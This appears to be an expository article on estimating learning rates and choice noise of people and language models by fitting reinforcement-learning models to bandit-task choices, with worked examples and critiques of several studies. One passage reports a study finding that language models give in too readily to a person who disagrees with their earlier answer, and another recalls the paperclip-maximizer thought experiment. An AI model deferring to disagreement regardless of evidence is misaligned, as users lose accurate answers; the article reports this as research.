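# Inferring the learning and decision traits of AI agents by fitting cognitive models to their choices

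## What it means to estimate an AI agent's traits from its choices

Fitting a cognitive model to an agent's choices is a way to estimate the agent's traits from its behavior alone. An observer gives the agent a simple task, usually a long series of choices between a few options whose payoffs the agent has to discover, and writes down a small mathematical model of how a learner might do the task. The model contains a few unknown numbers, called latent parameters. One might represent how much a surprising outcome changes the learner's expectations, and another how closely its choices follow those expectations. The observer looks for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable and interprets them as traits of the agent.

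Psychologists and neuroscientists developed the technique in studies of animals and people, and computational psychiatrists use it to compare patients with healthy volunteers. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial agents, chiefly language models. It is useful for these models because a company that buys access to one, or a regulator who wants to examine one, can often ask it questions but can't inspect its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds. They therefore have to rely mostly on the model's choices.

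### Patients as the first subjects

*Computational psychiatry* (Montague, Dolan and colleagues, 2012) set out the aims of the field when it had barely begun. Psychiatry had knowledge of molecules and descriptions of conditions such as depression and schizophrenia, but it lacked an account of the levels in between. Drugs that slow the reabsorption of serotonin relieve depression in many patients, but nobody could explain in any detail why. Decision-making looked like a good place to start, because most psychiatric conditions involve odd decisions as well as odd moods. A depressed patient chooses not to explore, a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder repeatedly washes clean hands, and an addicted patient takes the drug while acknowledging the damage. If a model with a handful of parameters describes ordinary choices, the same model with unusual parameter values might describe some disorders.

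Montague and colleagues used the term "computational phenotype" for a measurable behavioral or neural type defined by a computational model. Two of their examples come from economic games. In each of the trust game's ten rounds, an investor receives $20 and chooses how much to send to a trustee. The amount sent is tripled, and the trustee may return any part of it. A model of how each player estimates the other's dislike of unfair splits could reliably sort players into types from eight rounds. In the stag hunt, two players earn more by trapping a stag together than by catching rabbits alone. A model fitted to players' choices in this game placed 12 of 17 participants with autism closer to a fixed strategy than to one that reasons about the partner's beliefs, and placed the other five closer to the reasoning strategy. Montague and colleagues called the autism result preliminary and acknowledged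 that nobody had yet tried computational phenotyping on a large scale.

In *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016) describe the basic procedure as building a model of a behavioral or neural process, then using measured responses to infer the parameters of one person or a group. In *Advances in the computational understanding of mental illness*, Huys, Browning and colleagues (2020) favor generative models, which can be run through the same experiment to compare their choices with the real ones. A descriptive model can match the statistics of the data and still reveal little about what produced them.

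### The bandit task and its two equations

The most common task is the bandit task, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a teaching example in which a participant chooses 1,000 times between two machines. The machines pay out with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, which the participant doesn't know at the start.

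The standard model of learning in this task, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, keeps an expected value V for each machine and changes it after each payoff r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the old expectation. Suppose V is 0.50 and α is 0.2. A payoff of 1 gives a prediction error of 0.50, and V rises by a fifth of that, to 0.60. If the next pull of the same machine pays nothing, the error is −0.60 and V falls to 0.48. With α at 0.8, the same two outcomes would raise V to 0.90 and then lower it to 0.18.

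The learning rate α also determines how long past outcomes affect the agent's estimates. Each new outcome from a machine multiplies the weight of earlier ones from that machine by 1 − α. After ten more outcomes, a payoff keeps about 11 percent of its original weight if α is 0.2, and practically none if α is 0.8. A high rate suits changing odds, and a low rate suits steady odds with noisy payoffs. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* notes that people can adjust their rate to the volatility of rewards.

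A second equation, the softmax rule, turns values into choices. The probability of choosing option k is

p(k) = exp(βV(k)) / Σ exp(βV(i))

where the sum runs over all the options and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choices follow the values. Take two machines with values 0.60 and 0.40. At β = 0 the better one gets half the choices, at β = 5 it gets 73 percent, and at β = 20 it gets 98 percent. Estimation runs the two equations backwards, searching for the α and β under which the observed choices have the highest likelihood.

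This search can return an α even when a different process produced the choices. Wilson and Collins describe two such processes alongside the value model. A player who follows win-stay-lose-shift repeats an option that was just rewarded and switches away from one that was not, apart from some random choices, and keeps no running values. A "choice kernel" tracks only how often the player has recently picked each option and favors the frequent ones, regardless of reward. Even for plain value learning, the mathematics of fitting has received less attention than the method's popularity would suggest. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) found that the problem still had no well-established general definition.

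### What the fits have found in people

Fitting a model to choices can reveal a difference that test scores don't show. In *Multiple Dissociations Between Comorbid Depression and Anxiety on Reward and Punishment Processing*, 75 controls and 46 participants with depression did equally well on a learning task (66 and 65 percent correct during training). Yet the median learning rate after gains was 0.26 among the controls and 0.11 in the depressed group (p = 0.008). The softmax parameter did not differ reliably. The spread within each group was much wider than the gap between the medians, though, so one person's learning rate would be a poor predictor of their group.

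*Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) pooled 27 articles covering 3,085 people, 1,242 of them patients. No parameter appeared in all 27 articles. A conventional meta-analysis of the fitted values found only one reliable difference, a lower inverse temperature in patients. Pike and Robinson then used each article's fitted model to simulate its participants' choices on five new tasks, and fitted one common set of models to the simulated choices. In this second analysis, the difference in inverse temperature almost vanished. Patients had higher learning rates for punishment, by 0.107 standard deviations, and slightly lower learning rates for reward, by 0.021.

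Those effects are small: if the parameter follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.107 puts about 54 percent of patients above the typical control. The switch from inverse temperature to learning rate is probably more instructive. The conventional analysis could compare a parameter only across the articles that reported it, while the simulations covered all 27. Of those, 19 reported inverse temperature and 14 reported the punishment learning rate. So the trait that seemed to distinguish patients from controls depended on which articles were included and how Pike and Robinson combined them.

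Later work has not settled the question. *Reward and punishment learning among people with a lifetime history of anxiety* found higher punishment learning rates in people with such a history. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* found that core reinforcement learning was intact in people who take little pleasure in things. On anxiety alone, the review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* finds that some studies report altered learning rates, some report trouble adjusting the rate when the environment changes, and some report no relationship.

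### The proposal to study machines the same way

Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, proposed applying these tools to artificial agents. They argued that any agent acting in a large, changing and partly hidden environment faces a problem too hard to solve exactly. It has to approximate, and approximations go wrong in ways that an observer can learn to recognize. This argument applies whatever the agent is made of, so it does not require machines to resemble brains.

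Some agents solve the wrong problem. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that maximizes paperclips and converts the Earth into factories. Schulz and Dayan see something similar in human anxiety, where avoiding catastrophe becomes so important that a person's caution looks unreasonable to everyone else. Other agents carry habits into an environment where those habits do harm. In one experiment, a cup of food retreated from chicks at twice the speed of their approach and came nearer if they backed away, so their built-in tendency to approach food moved it farther away. An agent may also face the right problem in the right environment and still compute a poor answer. For example, an agent that stores values from past experience, without a model of how the world works, may persist with an action after the action stops producing rewards.

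Path dependence is the case most relevant to choice experiments. A child who grows up where promised rewards fail to arrive does well to take what is available immediately. If the child then moves to a reliable home, they may never wait long enough to learn that waiting now brings the promised rewards. Reinforcement learning agents also generally collect their own experience, so an early habit can prevent them from getting the evidence that would correct it.

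Schulz and Dayan also expected machines to have more mechanical faults, and imagined a diagnostic manual for computers called the "DSM5c". Machines are brittle when parts fail. Some controllers act less as uncertainty rises, so they stop learning just when they need to learn. Trading programs that withdraw from a sharply moving market make the swing worse. Schulz and Dayan also expected machines to lack social sense, and gave the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive talk from its users. That last expectation is now dated, because current language models train on an enormous record of people talking to one another.

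Schulz and Dayan argue for studying an agent's behavior, even though an engineer could in principle inspect its internals, because a network's function is spread over millions of weights. They call reprogramming those weights directly "a fool's errand" and suggest looking instead at the settings of the agent's heuristics: how much it relies on planning, how rich it expects the environment to be (which governs exploration), and how changeable it expects the environment to be (which governs the speed of learning and forgetting). Someone who found a bad setting might be able to reset it. Schulz and Dayan don't fit a model to any agent, and they describe the ideas as being in their infancy. They also assume that such settings exist inside the machine, which is an open question for language models.

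### Language models as participants

Within a few years, researchers were running language models through psychology experiments much as they would human volunteers. In a slot-machine task, the experimenter describes the machines in words, includes the record of earlier choices and payoffs in the prompt, and asks for the next choice. The experimenter then adds the outcome to the record and asks again. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) draws on earlier studies of this kind, including ones on whether language models explore and whether they learn at different rates from good and bad outcomes.

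Researchers also do the reverse and train language models to predict people's choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares several of these with conventional cognitive models. On one set of human choices in a two-armed bandit, the language model Centaur has an error of about 0.30, against 0.42 for the cognitive model and 0.69 for guessing. On another learning task, the two models have nearly the same error. The cognitive model's advantage is that a reader can interpret its few parameters. Centaur can predict a person's next choice more accurately, but it doesn't estimate that person's learning rate.

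When the participant is a language model, its weights stay fixed throughout the task. It chooses differently on trial 50 than on trial 1 because its prompt now contains the outcomes of the 49 earlier trials. This adaptation to the history in the prompt is called in-context learning. The term "learning rate" can be misleading here because it may suggest that the weights are changing.

### Three quantities with one name

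In engineering, the "learning rate" is the step size used in training. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its error, and the learning rate scales each adjustment. An engineer sets the rate or picks an optimizer, such as Adam, that adapts it during training. Either way, the rate is recorded, and it plays no part in how the network runs after training ends.

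An agent that keeps updating while it acts may have a learning rate of its own. In the simplest case, the agent is a short program that stores a V for each option and applies the update rule above, with α = 0.2 written in the code. That is its true learning rate, so an estimate of 0.35 fitted to its choices is wrong. A neural network that keeps training while it acts also has a true step size, but how fast its behavior changes depends on the network and on how often it trains, so a fitted α need not match the step size.

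No line of code sets the learning rate that an observer fits to an agent's in-context learning. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from trial to trial in its internal activity, on a series of bandit problems and then froze its weights. The frozen network still learned new bandits about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for the purpose. On a task that alternated between stable and volatile payoffs, its measured learning rate rose in the volatile stretches, as it does in people. Those rates were orders of magnitude higher than the training step size of 0.00005.

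In this network, the fitted learning rate reflected an internal mechanism that controlled how fast the network adapted. About 37 percent of the units tracked how volatile the payoffs were, and when the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked volatility most closely, the measured learning rate fell. The researchers had to inspect and alter the network to establish this, which an outsider cannot do, and the result still does not show that the network computes V + α(r − V).

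The same training method can produce learning that the rule describes badly. Wang and colleagues also recreated a test from the 1940s in which monkeys saw the same two objects six times, with food always under the same one. The monkeys learned to guess on the first showing and use the outcome to choose from then on, and the artificial agent appeared to learn in a similar way. After one failure, such a learner knows that the *other* object is the right one, but the rule above changes only the value of the object chosen.

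A fitted learning rate can also depend on the length of the experiment. For example, an agent that keeps a plain average of each option's payoffs updates its estimate after the nth outcome by V ← V + (1/n)(r − V). This is the usual update rule with a learning rate of 1/n, which falls from 1 on the first outcome to 1/10 on the tenth and 1/100 on the hundredth. Fitting a model with a constant α will still produce a value, which tends to be lower the longer the task runs. That value may roughly describe the session, but it is misleading as a trait of the agent because it depends partly on how many trials the experimenter chose to run.

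Research on people has run into the same difficulty. *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* attributes its participants' flatter learning curves to the strategies they preferred, and warns that earlier work may have mistaken such preferences for effects of the learning rate. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* notes that fitted results depend on the model's assumptions. As a partial remedy, it describes a task designed so that the learning rate on each trial can be calculated directly from the data, without a choice model. If a participant states an expectation of 0.50, receives 1 and then states 0.60, the learning rate on that trial was 0.2, because the expectation moved a fifth of the way to the outcome. Agreement between these direct measurements and a fit is a reason to trust the fit.

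Whether a fitted parameter tells an outsider something reliable about an agent depends on how it is used. If the goal is to forecast the agent's next choices in the same task, α and β need only predict well, and it hardly matters whether they correspond to anything inside the agent. To claim that one language model overreacts to bad news more than another, an auditor also needs data that single out one set of parameter values and a cognitive model whose learning rate does not also reflect some other habit. To predict how the language model will behave later in an untested task, the auditor also needs estimates that stay stable when the wording, payoffs and length of the task change.

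## Collecting an agent's choices and fitting a model to them

Wilson and Collins's ten rules from 2019 are a good standard for fitting models to the choices of both people and language models. Before collecting real data, researchers should follow the first six: design an experiment that brings out the process of interest, write down competing models, simulate them all, choose a fitting method, confirm that it recovers known parameters, and confirm that model comparison picks the right model. The other four are to run the experiment and look at the data without a model, test the winning model against the real behavior, analyze it, and report the results in full. The order matters because fitting can't repair a badly designed task. Researchers studying language models may be tempted to skip the early steps because the choices are so easy to collect.

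### Building the record of choices

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had an early Claude model play slot machines in four imaginary casinos. Each casino had two machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. The model visited each casino 24 times in random order, making 96 choices, and the researchers ran the task 50 times. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to choose 100 times between Planet X and Planet Y, where each visit yielded 100 gold coins or nothing. They ran each condition 200 times.

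In both experiments, a short program draws the rewards and updates the history in the prompt. Small details of the prompt's wording can matter. For example, the casino prompt includes the total number of visits, 96, and trying an unfamiliar machine is worth more with 90 visits left than with two.

Labels need care because a language model may favor a letter or a position before it has seen any payoff. On the first trial, the models in the planet task almost always chose X, although nothing distinguished the two planets. In one condition X paid off with probability 0.75 and Y with probability 0.25, so this habit led the models to the better planet from the start and could be mistaken for fast learning. Schubert and colleagues instead gave the machines random letters, left out U and I because they carry meaning, and shuffled the order. This stops the bias from favoring the same machine every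 time, though it doesn't remove the bias from any single run.

To deal with the bias within a run, the choice model needs a term for it. Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a constant preference B for the left-hand option:

p(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(V(right) − V(left) − B)))

They then fitted the simulated choices with and without B. Leaving B out made the estimates of both α and β much worse, because a model based only on payoffs has to treat a steady preference for one side as noise.

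Each run should also start with nothing carried over from earlier runs. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends the programming interface over the chat website, which may carry memory or custom instructions between sessions. Some research software stores replies and reuses them when a prompt is repeated, which would make an agent look more consistent than it is. Providers also update models without changing their names, so Lin advises researchers to record the exact version, the date, the full prompts and the raw replies.

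An agent sometimes replies with something other than one of the options. Wang and colleagues limited each reply to a single token, the word or fragment a language model produces at each step, and counted anything other than X or Y as a choice that earned nothing. This keeps every run at 100 trials, but a learning model fitted to these data will treat a formatting error as a lower-than-expected payoff. It would be safer to discard the invalid reply, ask again from the same history, and report how often this happened.

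The rate of invalid outputs also helps to interpret results. At the highest sampling temperature, Gemini's winnings fell from about 74 rewards per run to about 50. Most of the loss probably came from noisier choices, since the share of visits to the better planet fell from 98 to 65 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid outputs, but these made up around 2 percent, and two invalid answers in 100 can directly account for at most two lost rewards.

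An agent limited to a one-token reply cannot write out its reasoning. An agent that may reason first can count the wins on each machine and compare averages, and a model fitted to its choices then describes that procedure. An auditor should normally test the agent in the mode in which people will use it, though the provider may limit the options. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5, users can switch reasoning off only at an effort level of "high" or below.

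Sampling temperature affects β. A language model gives each token a score, divides the scores by the temperature and applies the same softmax formula as the choice model. An agent that chooses X with probability 0.711 at temperature 1 chooses it with probability 0.611 at temperature 2 and always chooses it at temperature 0. Doubling the temperature should therefore halve the fitted β, so a fitted β depends on both the agent and its temperature setting.

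Wang and colleagues tested four combinations of temperature and "top-p", which restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. They concluded that the behavior was robust to these settings. However, two of the four had a top-p of 0.5. With only two options, the more likely one nearly always has at least half the probability, so only that option can be sampled and the choice is almost deterministic at any temperature. The evidence for robustness therefore has to come mainly from the other two settings.

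Some models no longer support these controls. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top-p. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts them with reasoning set to "none". Lin points out that even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies, because of unannounced updates and rounding differences in the hardware.

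### What an AI agent permits that a patient does not

In a learning task, each trial depends on all the earlier ones, so a patient reaches trial 50 with a particular history only once. An observer can return a language model to exactly that position by resending the same prompt as many times as needed. The observer can also change one line of the history. For example, if the last pull of machine X paid off, changing that payoff to zero and resending the prompt shows how much that outcome affects the next choice. This comparison doesn't require a choice model, so it is a useful check on a fitted learning rate.

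Some providers also reveal the probability of each possible answer. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives an option's probability as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The options' probabilities sum to at most one, and the remainder is the probability of other text. When the answers are single letters, *LightDecision-1* (2026) divides each letter's probability by the sum for all the letters offered. If X has a probability of 0.60 and Y has 0.20, their choice probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The remaining 0.20 is the expected rate of invalid answers at temperature 1.

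Only some models provide these numbers. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, could obtain probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, but none from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it covered. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, users quote an error message indicating that these probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models.

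Reasoning also makes the probabilities less useful where they are available. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the answer is often settled, so the final letter has a probability near 0 or 1. Fitting the cognitive model requires the probability averaged over the reasoning the agent might have written, which an observer can estimate by repeating the whole request from the same history. With 100 repeats, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points.

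### Why 200 runs are not 200 individuals

Wang and colleagues report 95 percent confidence intervals across "200 simulated participants", which are all runs of GPT-4.1 with the same weights. The runs differ because of chance in the payoffs and in the sampling of answers, and because of anything the experimenter randomizes. In a study of 200 patients, such an interval would reflect differences between people and support a conclusion about similar patients.

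In one of their results, both planets paid off with probability 0.25, and DeepSeek earned 24.60 ± 0.62 rewards per run at the strictest setting. Any player would average about 25 here, whatever its strategy, and luck in the payoffs alone would produce an interval of about ±0.60. The reported interval therefore mostly reflects that luck and provides almost no information about the model.

In *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), Lin uses the term pseudoreplication for analyzing responses from one source as though they came from independent participants. Lin allows that runs in fresh contexts may be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers, but warns that counting them as participants inflates the sample size and narrows the intervals. Running the agent a hundred times as often can make an interval ten times narrower, but the experiment still tests only one model with one prompt.

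The unit of sampling depends on the claim. For a claim about GPT-4.1 with a particular prompt, the unit is the run, and the interval shows how precise the estimated average is. A claim about GPT-4.1 in general needs many prompts, and a claim about language models needs many models. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive. By that standard, the results from the three models in the planet task describe only those three.

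### One fit by hand

Three choices are enough to show how fitting works. An agent chooses X and receives 1, chooses X again and receives 0, then chooses Y and receives 0. The values of X and Y both start at 0, and the parameters to test are α = 0.3 and β = 3.

| Trial | Choice | Reward | V(X) before | V(Y) before | Probability of the choice | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
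| 2 | X | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.711 | −0.341 |
| 3 | Y | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.348 | −1.057 |

On the first trial the values are equal, so each option has probability 0.5. The reward of 1 raises V(X) to 0.30, and the softmax rule gives X a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)), or 0.711, on the second trial. The agent chooses X again but gets no reward, so V(X) falls by three tenths, from 0.30 to 0.21. Y then has a probability of 0.348 on the third trial.

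The likelihood of the record is the product of the three probabilities, about 0.124. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is the sum of the last column, about −2.09. Researchers work with the sum because a product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. At each step the calculation uses the agent's real choices and rewards. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, describe this as using the code that could simulate an agent to evaluate the probability of each observed action.

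Maximum likelihood estimation repeats the calculation for other parameter values and keeps those with the highest log-likelihood. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, the model does slightly worse than choosing at random, which has a log-likelihood of −2.08. Raising α to 0.9 increases the model's log-likelihood to −1.60. The highest possible value, −1.39, comes from an α of 1 and an infinitely large β. These values describe an agent that judges each option only by its latest outcome, always takes the better option and chooses at random when they tie. Three choices are too few to support that conclusion, and short records often push maximum likelihood estimates to such extremes.

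If the observer could read the agent's answer probabilities, the same three trials that gave a useless estimate from the sampled choices would give the exact values of α and β, provided the agent follows the model exactly. Suppose the agent gave X a probability of 0.711 on the second trial and Y a probability of 0.348 on the third. The log-odds in favor of X are then 0.90 and 0.63. In the model these equal βα and βα(1 − α), so their ratio, 0.7, must be 1 − α, which makes α 0.3 and β 3. A real agent will follow the model only roughly, so the observer can weight the logarithm of each option's fitted probability by the agent's own probability for that option, and choose the α and β that maximize the total.

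### Ways to estimate the parameters

Maximum likelihood needs no assumptions beyond the choice model and works well with long records, but finding the best-fitting parameters is difficult. Most programs start from a guess and adjust it until no small change improves the fit, which may leave them at a local maximum. Wilson and Collins recommend starting from many random points and keeping the best result. They also warn that an estimate at the edge of its permitted range is often a sign of a problem.

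In the planet task, for example, Wang and colleagues capped β at 5, and most of their average estimates were above 4.98. They interpret this as real determinism, though they later allow that the model may be wrong. Suppose rewards count as 1 and 0. When both planets give a reward a quarter of the time, an agent that has only tried X will value it at about 0.25, and a β of 5 then gives X a probability of only 0.78. DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after just 3 percent of losses at the strictest setting, so under that coding the cap kept β too low to describe their behavior.

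*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, first released in 2025, explains why the search can get stuck. In the model it analyzes, a reward received s trials ago contributes to an option's value with weight αβ(1 − α)^s. With α = 0.2 and β = 5, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. Because the parameters enter through products and powers, the problem is not convex, meaning it lacks the bowl shape that guarantees every downhill path ends at the lowest point.

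The proposed method drops the requirement that the weights shrink by a constant factor and requires only that older rewards never count for more than newer ones. This relaxed problem is convex, so a computer can solve it reliably. A second step searches from several starting points for the α and β whose weights come closest to the relaxed solution. The relaxed solution also gives a limit on how well the original model could fit the choices. If an ordinary search comes close to that limit, further searching could improve the fit only slightly.

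*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* compares the methods on 1,000 simulated records of 200 choices each. In the simplest two-option task, a Monte Carlo method, which samples many plausible parameter values, was the most accurate and took about 1.4 seconds per record. Repeated local search took about 0.4 seconds, and the convex method reached similar accuracy in roughly 0.1 seconds, including the recovery of α and β. At these speeds, fitting 10,000 runs of a language model would take about four hours with the Monte Carlo method and a quarter of an hour with the convex method. The saving comes with a restriction, since the model in these tests lets the value of an unchosen option decay, while the Rescorla-Wagner rule leaves it unchanged.

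A prior is a distribution over parameter values that represents how plausible they are before seeing the data. The maximum a posteriori estimate is the set of values that maximizes the prior times the likelihood. Schubert and colleagues used a nearly flat prior for the learning rate and a gamma distribution with parameters 1.2 and 5 for β, based on earlier work on human choices. If the 5 is the distribution's scale, which makes the average β 6, these priors change the estimates for the three-choice record from a learning rate of 1 and an infinite β to about 0.92 and 1.9. These estimates are more plausible, but most of the information about β now comes from the prior. Priors help most when records are short, but a bad prior also does the most harm then. A prior based on human choices could be misleading for an agent run at temperature 0, whose choices may be best fit by a very large β.

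Hierarchical fitting estimates the prior from the data. It assumes that participants' parameters come from a common distribution, and fits that distribution and the individual parameters together. This pulls the estimates for participants with noisy data closer to the group average. The method suits patients, who are different people from one population. Wang and colleagues treated runs as the participants, so their group average describes one language model under one condition, and the spread around it describes variation between runs. When every run has the same settings, it is also reasonable to try fitting a single α and β to all of them. A hierarchical model is more informative when its groups are different prompts or language models.

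Some choice models have no usable likelihood, for instance when the agent makes decisions that the observer never sees. Wilson and Collins point to approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates behavior under many parameter values and keeps the values whose results resemble the data. A researcher can also train a neural network to estimate the known parameters behind simulated records, then apply it to the real record. Training takes effort, but each later estimate is almost instant, which suits an auditor processing thousands of runs. The danger is that the network returns a plausible learning rate for any record, even one from an agent unlike any in its training data.

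All these methods need the same test, parameter recovery on simulated choices, before anyone interprets their estimates.

### When an extra parameter pays for itself

A model with more parameters nearly always fits the same data better, even if the extra ones capture only noise. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for them:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × ln(T)

where k is the number of parameters and T the number of choices. The model with the lowest BIC wins. For the 96 choices in the casino task, ln(96) is 4.56, so one more parameter must raise the log-likelihood by half of that, about 2.3, to pay for itself. In other words, it has to make the observed choices about ten times as probable.

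Schubert and colleagues used the BIC to compare a model with one learning rate against a model with separate rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. They turned each model's BIC into a probability by computing exp(−BIC/2) and dividing by the total for both models. The model with two rates had an average probability of 0.93. In a single run, a probability of 0.93 would mean that the extra parameter had raised the log-likelihood by about 4.9, roughly twice the increase needed to offset the BIC's penalty for adding it.

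Wilson and Collins recommend testing the model-selection criterion on simulated data. They generated choices from five models, fitted all five to each simulated record, and counted how often BIC selected the model that had generated it. When choices were noisy, BIC selected their most complex model, which combined value learning with a tendency to repeat choices, for only 30 percent of the records that model had generated. But when BIC did select it, it was the true source 97 percent of the time. A result favoring random responding was much weaker evidence, because that model was the true source only 54 percent of the time. BIC often chose a model that was too simple under these conditions, so an extra parameter may be real even when BIC favors a model without it.

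With language models, it is often better to compare fitted models by how well they predict new data. Wilson and Collins describe testing a fitted model on data held back from the fit, but note that researchers may have too few data, or trials that depend too much on one another. With a language model, researchers can collect new runs, fit the competing models to the earlier runs, and see which model best predicts the new runs. An unnecessary parameter tends to worsen these predictions, so no formula is needed to penalize it.

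Neither approach can select a model that was left out of the comparison. Wilson and Collins recommend including competing models that could plausibly fit best, such as the choice kernel, which ignores rewards and follows past choices. Both models in the casino comparison learn only from payoffs, so the probability of 0.93 favors two learning rates over one but doesn't rule out a habit of repeating choices as the explanation. Wang and colleagues fitted a single learning model and suggest adding perseveration and formatting errors next. They also generated choices from the fitted model for a posterior predictive check, which can reveal a poor model even when there is no other model to compare it with.

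## Estimating learning rates

In a model with one learning rate, the agent is assumed to learn as much from outcomes that are worse than expected as from those that are better. To test this assumption, researchers fit separate rates for different kinds of outcome and compare the fitted values. They can estimate each added rate only from a task in which that rate affects the agent's choices.

### Good and bad surprises

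The most common extension has one rate for positive prediction errors and another for negative ones:

V ← V + α⁺(r − V) when r is above V

V ← V + α⁻(r − V) when r is below V

The payoffs have to be random so that the same machine produces both positive and negative prediction errors. When a machine pays either 1 or 0, α⁺ is the learning rate after rewarded trials and α⁻ is the rate after unrewarded ones, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* notes.

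The casino task of Schubert and colleagues had four casinos with two machines each. In one casino both machines paid off with probability 0.25, in another both paid off with probability 0.75, and in the other two one machine paid off with probability 0.25 and the other with probability 0.75. The casinos with equal machines are useful because their payoffs don't justify a lasting preference, but a learner that mostly ignores losses will still tend to stay with whichever machine paid first.

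The fitted α⁺ was much higher than α⁻. The preprint reports 0.87 and 0.10 and lists the model as Claude 1.3, while the published version reports 0.86 and 0.08 and lists it as Claude 1.2. People in the original experiment showed a weaker asymmetry in the same direction.

To see what such rates imply, count a win as 1 and suppose that a machine's value is 0.50. One win raises it to about 0.94, while one loss lowers it only to 0.45. After the win, it takes six losses in a row to bring the value back below 0.50. If the learner keeps playing a machine that wins with probability p, the value will average

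pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

in the long run. With rates of 0.87 and 0.10, a machine that wins a quarter of the time has an average value of 0.74, and one that wins three quarters of the time has 0.96. The learner still ranks the machines correctly, but it greatly overvalues the bad one.

*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, measures optimism bias as α⁺ − α⁻, which is 0.77 here. This difference mixes the asymmetry between the two rates with the overall speed of learning. The long-run value depends only on the ratio of the rates, so an agent with rates of 0.50 and 0.10 overvalues a machine as much as one with rates of 0.10 and 0.02, even though their optimism scores would be 0.40 and 0.08. It is better to report both rates.

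Schubert and colleagues found the same asymmetry, a higher α⁺ than α⁻, in all seven models they added for the published version of their paper: Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 and four versions of Llama 2. They also found it in the original Claude model across six variants of the task, which used two to four machines per casino and two pairs of payoffs.

Within the Llama 2 family, training on human preferences increased the difference between the rates by about 0.21. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced it by about 0.27. These effects come from only four models, so they are weak evidence about larger or more heavily trained models.

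### The option not chosen

An agent might have a high α⁺ because it gives more weight to good news or to news that its choice was right. These two explanations predict the same behavior when the agent sees only the payoff of the machine it chose. They predict different behavior when the prompt also includes what the other machine would have paid, because a win on the unchosen machine is good news about that machine but suggests that the choice was wrong.

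Schubert and colleagues included this feedback in a second task, with payoffs of plus or minus one point and 40 visits to each casino. In half of the casinos the machines won with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and in the other half 0.4 and 0.1. The researchers fitted four learning rates, a positive and a negative one for the chosen machine and the same pair for the unchosen machine.

For the chosen machine, α⁺ was again higher than α⁻. For the unchosen machine the order reversed, and the model learned more when that machine did worse than expected. An agent that simply favored good news would have had a higher α⁺ for both. The researchers then reduced the four rates to two:

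| | Better than expected | Worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen machine | confirmatory rate | disconfirmatory rate |
| Unchosen machine | disconfirmatory rate | confirmatory rate |

This simpler model had an average probability of 0.92 when compared with the model that had four learning rates. The confirmatory rate was clearly the higher of its two learning rates, a pattern psychologists call confirmation bias.

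The name suggests a broader trait than the experiment measured. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that language models gave too much weight to advice that opposed an answer they had already given. The suggested explanation is that training on human preferences makes models defer to people. A model might therefore learn little from slot machine payouts that count against its choice, yet give in too easily to a person who disagrees with it.

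### Outcomes of someone else's choices

In people, the asymmetry disappears when somebody else makes the choice. Schubert and colleagues tested whether this also holds for a language model by mixing two kinds of visit in the prompt's history. In 40 visits the model chose a machine itself, and in another 40 the model read that "someone else" had played a machine and how much the machine had paid. The other player used both machines equally often, and that player's winnings did not count toward the model's total.

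The agent's fitted learning rates for its own choices were 0.35 after positive prediction errors and 0.08 after negative ones. A single rate was enough for the other player's choices. The cognitive model with three rates in total had an average probability of 0.77 when compared with a four-rate model.

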